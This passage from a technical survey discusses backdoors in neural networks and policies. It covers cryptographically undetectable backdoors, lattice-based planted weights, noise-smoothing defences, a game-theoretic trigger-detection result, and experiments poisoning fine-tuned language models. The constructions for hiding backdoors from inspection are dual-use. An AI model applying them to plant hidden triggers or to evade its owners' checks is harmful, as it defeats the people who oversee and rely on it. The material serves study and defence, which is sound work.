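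A simple test that sums the squared entries of the matrix comes close to that limit. For an honest matrix, the sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). Backdooring the matrix lowers the average by about m, since each row then has almost no component along z. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the average falls by 100 and the standard deviation is about 1,400, so the test would flag backdoored matrices only about three percentage points more often than honest ones.

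The backdoor's strength is the smallest output distance that an efficient attacker without z can achieve for any pair, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. This ratio is at least of order 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by a factor for how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the same example, the bound is about 10²⁷ before dividing by that factor. The limit on how small a distance attackers without z can achieve depends on the assumed hardness of lattice problems. With unlimited computing time, anyone could find z by trying every possibility, and the advantage would disappear.

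In an experiment with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the planted vector gave products Az with lengths of 1.6 to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other algorithms produced lengths of 0.03 to 0.13. But for m = 20 and 30, the planted lengths are far below the size for which the theorem guarantees statistical closeness. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect the difference, but they have not proved it.

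They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with n = 784 and m = 256. A linear classifier that used the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The network is therefore useful, but for these sizes √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees neither undetectability nor strength.

The condition on the later layers excludes an ordinary classifier with ten labels or a policy with only a few actions, because the last layer has to compress the data. The planted pairs would still collide in such a network, but outsiders might find other collisions in the compressing layers.

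For a policy, a false observation of this kind is also harmless by itself, because it hardly changes the policy's actions. A collision would do harm only if the true state had changed by z and the policy needed to act differently.

### The lattice results of November 2026

The white-box constructions depend on lattice problems being hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some of these problems. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, they are variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which use lattices with extra algebraic structure.

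The algorithm does not break the assumptions behind these backdoors, because a fast method for lattices with special structure does not solve the general case. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that there is at least one of two standard problems on arbitrary lattices that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve, and Bogdanov and colleagues also rely on worst-case lattice problems without that structure. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), three companion papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The signature backdoor does not need lattices, though an attacker who had built the signature scheme on structured ones might want to replace that scheme.

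The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that an independent panel of researchers expects the attack to improve, although breaking today's encryption with it would take a 302-digit number of quantum operations.

### Neutralising a trigger without finding it

An owner who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues do this by averaging the model's output over random noise added to the input. Their model h outputs a score between −1 and 1, which can change gradually with the input instead of flipping abruptly somewhere, as a classifier's label must.

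Let h̃ be the averaged model and σ the standard deviation of the noise. They prove two bounds:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖

average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√n.

The first bound holds for every model, no matter how an attacker built it. Its published proof omits a term, but the bound is correct, and its constant e√2 (about 3.8) can be replaced by about 0.8, as it can for noisy policies. The second bound requires the true function to have Lipschitz constant L and the inputs to be spread uniformly over a region of finite volume.

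Increasing σ extends the first bound to larger triggers, but it also increases the extra error that the second bound allows. Suppose every input number lies between 0 and 1 and the true score varies by at least 1 over the range of inputs. No two inputs are more than √n apart, so L is at least 1/√n, and the second bound allows an extra error of at least 2σ. Keeping this below 0.1 requires σ ≤ 0.05. Even with the better constant, the first bound then guarantees a change in score below ¼ only for triggers smaller than about 0.016.

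Goldwasser and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which L is at most n^(−3/4). But on inputs between 0 and 1, such a function varies by at most n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for n = 10,000, so the true function would be almost constant.

In practice, smoothing may reduce accuracy by less than the second bound allows, and the owner can measure the error of h̃ on clean data without the assumptions about the true function. The limit on trigger size still applies, so an attacker who knows σ can design a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let the signature backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the trigger.

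Christiano and colleagues describe another approach, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, that recovers reliable labels from a possibly backdoored model h when the true function f is known to be close to linear or polynomial. For example, suppose the inputs are bit strings, added without carrying, and f is linear, so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Instead of computing h(x), the owner picks r uniformly at random and computes h(x + r) − h(r). Both x + r and r are uniformly random strings, even if x contains a trigger. If h is wrong on 1% of random inputs, then for every x the result is correct with probability at least 98% over the choice of r.

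### Catching a randomly chosen trigger

An owner who has a suspicious input as well as the model is in a better position. Christiano and colleagues model this situation as a game. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with f*, another function from the class, which gives x* a different label but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

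The random trigger is essential to the defense. Without it, defense can fail even for a class with a VC dimension of only 1, such as the functions that output 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could choose the f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 at some other random point. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at one random point, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

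Christiano and colleagues prove that when the trigger is random and the defender has unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest possible chance of failure is of order Vε, where V is the VC dimension of the class. Detection is therefore reliable when ε is small compared with 1/V.

The defender tries to predict the label the original function would have given the suspicious input. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the received model, and uses a learning method to predict the suspicious input's label from them. Even if the model is backdoored, the sample contains no altered label at least 80% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the model's label for the suspicious input, the defender reports a trigger.

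The chance of failure is at most about 15Vε. If V is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, this bound is 1.5%. For a network with a V of 1,000,000, the bound is below 1% only if the attacker changes fewer than about one in 1.5 billion inputs.

If ε is as large as 1/V, the defender may have no way to succeed. The attacker can choose V points that the class can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, label them at random and then flip the label of x*. The altered labels are exactly as random as the original ones, so the defender cannot tell them apart.

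The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm for the class can replace it, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable for small enough ε.

Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. A leaf after k questions receives a fraction 2^(−k) of uniformly random inputs. Two trees that disagree at x* also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. If ε = 2^(−40), the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 40, so at least one leaf is 20 or more questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can reject any input that does.

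Efficient defence fails for general programs if certain cryptographic tools exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and obfuscates the program that computes it. When several programs behave the same way, obfuscation hides which one the attacker started from. To build f*, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which works everywhere except at x*, and writes the wrong label for x* into the program.

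The proof uses an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and the correct label. This program behaves exactly like f, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. Replacing the correct label with the wrong one is also undetectable, because the correct label looks like a random bit given the punctured key. An efficient defender therefore does hardly better than guessing, even when it is given x* and only one of the 2ⁿ inputs is altered.

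The game does not model the usual patch attack, in which the attacker chooses the patch and clean inputs never contain it, so its positive results do not directly apply to a policy facing that attack.

### Backdoors taught through labels

Poisoned training data give an attacker less freedom than direct control of the function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger. The rule may depend on a secret key, but it affects training only through the labels of m examples drawn from some distribution. The defender knows the rest of the training procedure and can read the trained model's weights.

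Kaneko proves that if this procedure installs the backdoor, a defender with m labelled examples of their own can reconstruct the rule. The defender runs the same training procedure on those examples to get a second backdoored model, then classifies each new input by checking whether the backdoor fires in that model. If the attacker's procedure misses at most 5% of triggers and fires falsely on at most 5% of other inputs, the defender's copy has the same error rates, apart from chance differences between training runs.

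An attacker cannot use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn, because the training procedure would have to learn it. This adds a computational limit to Manoj and Blum's theory of memorization capacity, which assumes the learner has unlimited computing time.

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule checked whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the products and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base models on the same number of examples.

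With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the single-position rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93%. On the 16-weight rule, both stayed close to 50%, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples. Both rules were secret, but the defender's models still learned the first, so secrecy alone didn't protect the attacker. The results on the 16-weight rule show a limit of fine-tuning more than of cryptography, since Kaneko notes that with only 16 numbers, the relevant difficulty is learning the rule by gradient-based training.

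In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if a text contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 5% error. Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of word choice. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

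The theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get. If one input in a million carries the trigger, collecting 10,000 of them takes ten billion inputs, and someone still has to recognise them. Kaneko tried to obtain labels without knowing the rule, by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers and recording which ones activated the backdoor. With one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

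The theorem also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs, and it requires the training examples to come from the distribution on which the backdoor will operate. Reinforcement learning does not exactly meet this second condition, because the states in the training data depend on the policy learned so far. An owner can find a fixed patch without the theorem, by comparing one triggered frame with its clean version.

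### The attacker's channel and the defender's task

These results do not contradict one another, because they give the attacker different means and set the defender different tasks.

| What the attacker controls | What the defender has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Detect a backdoor through queries | Impossible in general if one-way functions exist |
| Random numbers used in training | Detect a backdoor from the weights | Impossible for some networks if lattice problems are hard |
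| The function, but not the choice of trigger | Decide whether a given input is the trigger | Possible if few enough inputs change, but not always efficiently |
| Labels of training examples | Reconstruct the trigger rule from labelled examples | Possible with as many examples as the attacker used |
| The whole model, with a limit on trigger size | Keep the output stable | Possible by adding noise, at some cost in accuracy |

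In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, the attacker writes the signature check directly into the model. A poisoning attacker would have to use labelled examples to train the network to check signatures, and by Kaneko's theorem this can work only if the check is efficiently learnable from such examples. Goldwasser and colleagues' defender also has no triggered input to examine, while Kaneko's has many.

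The bounds for noisy and projected policies apply to the policy after the owner has changed its inputs, so the owner doesn't need to detect anything. But the projection theorem requires a Lipschitz constant, and the upper limits on this constant that an owner can calculate from the weights of ordinary networks are usually too large to be useful.

An owner who orders a policy from a supplier can also remove some of the ways an attacker could insert a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, so the owner could supply them or generate them jointly with the supplier. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also helps only an owner who is buying computing power, because if the supplier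 designs the training method too, there is no agreed procedure to check the training against.
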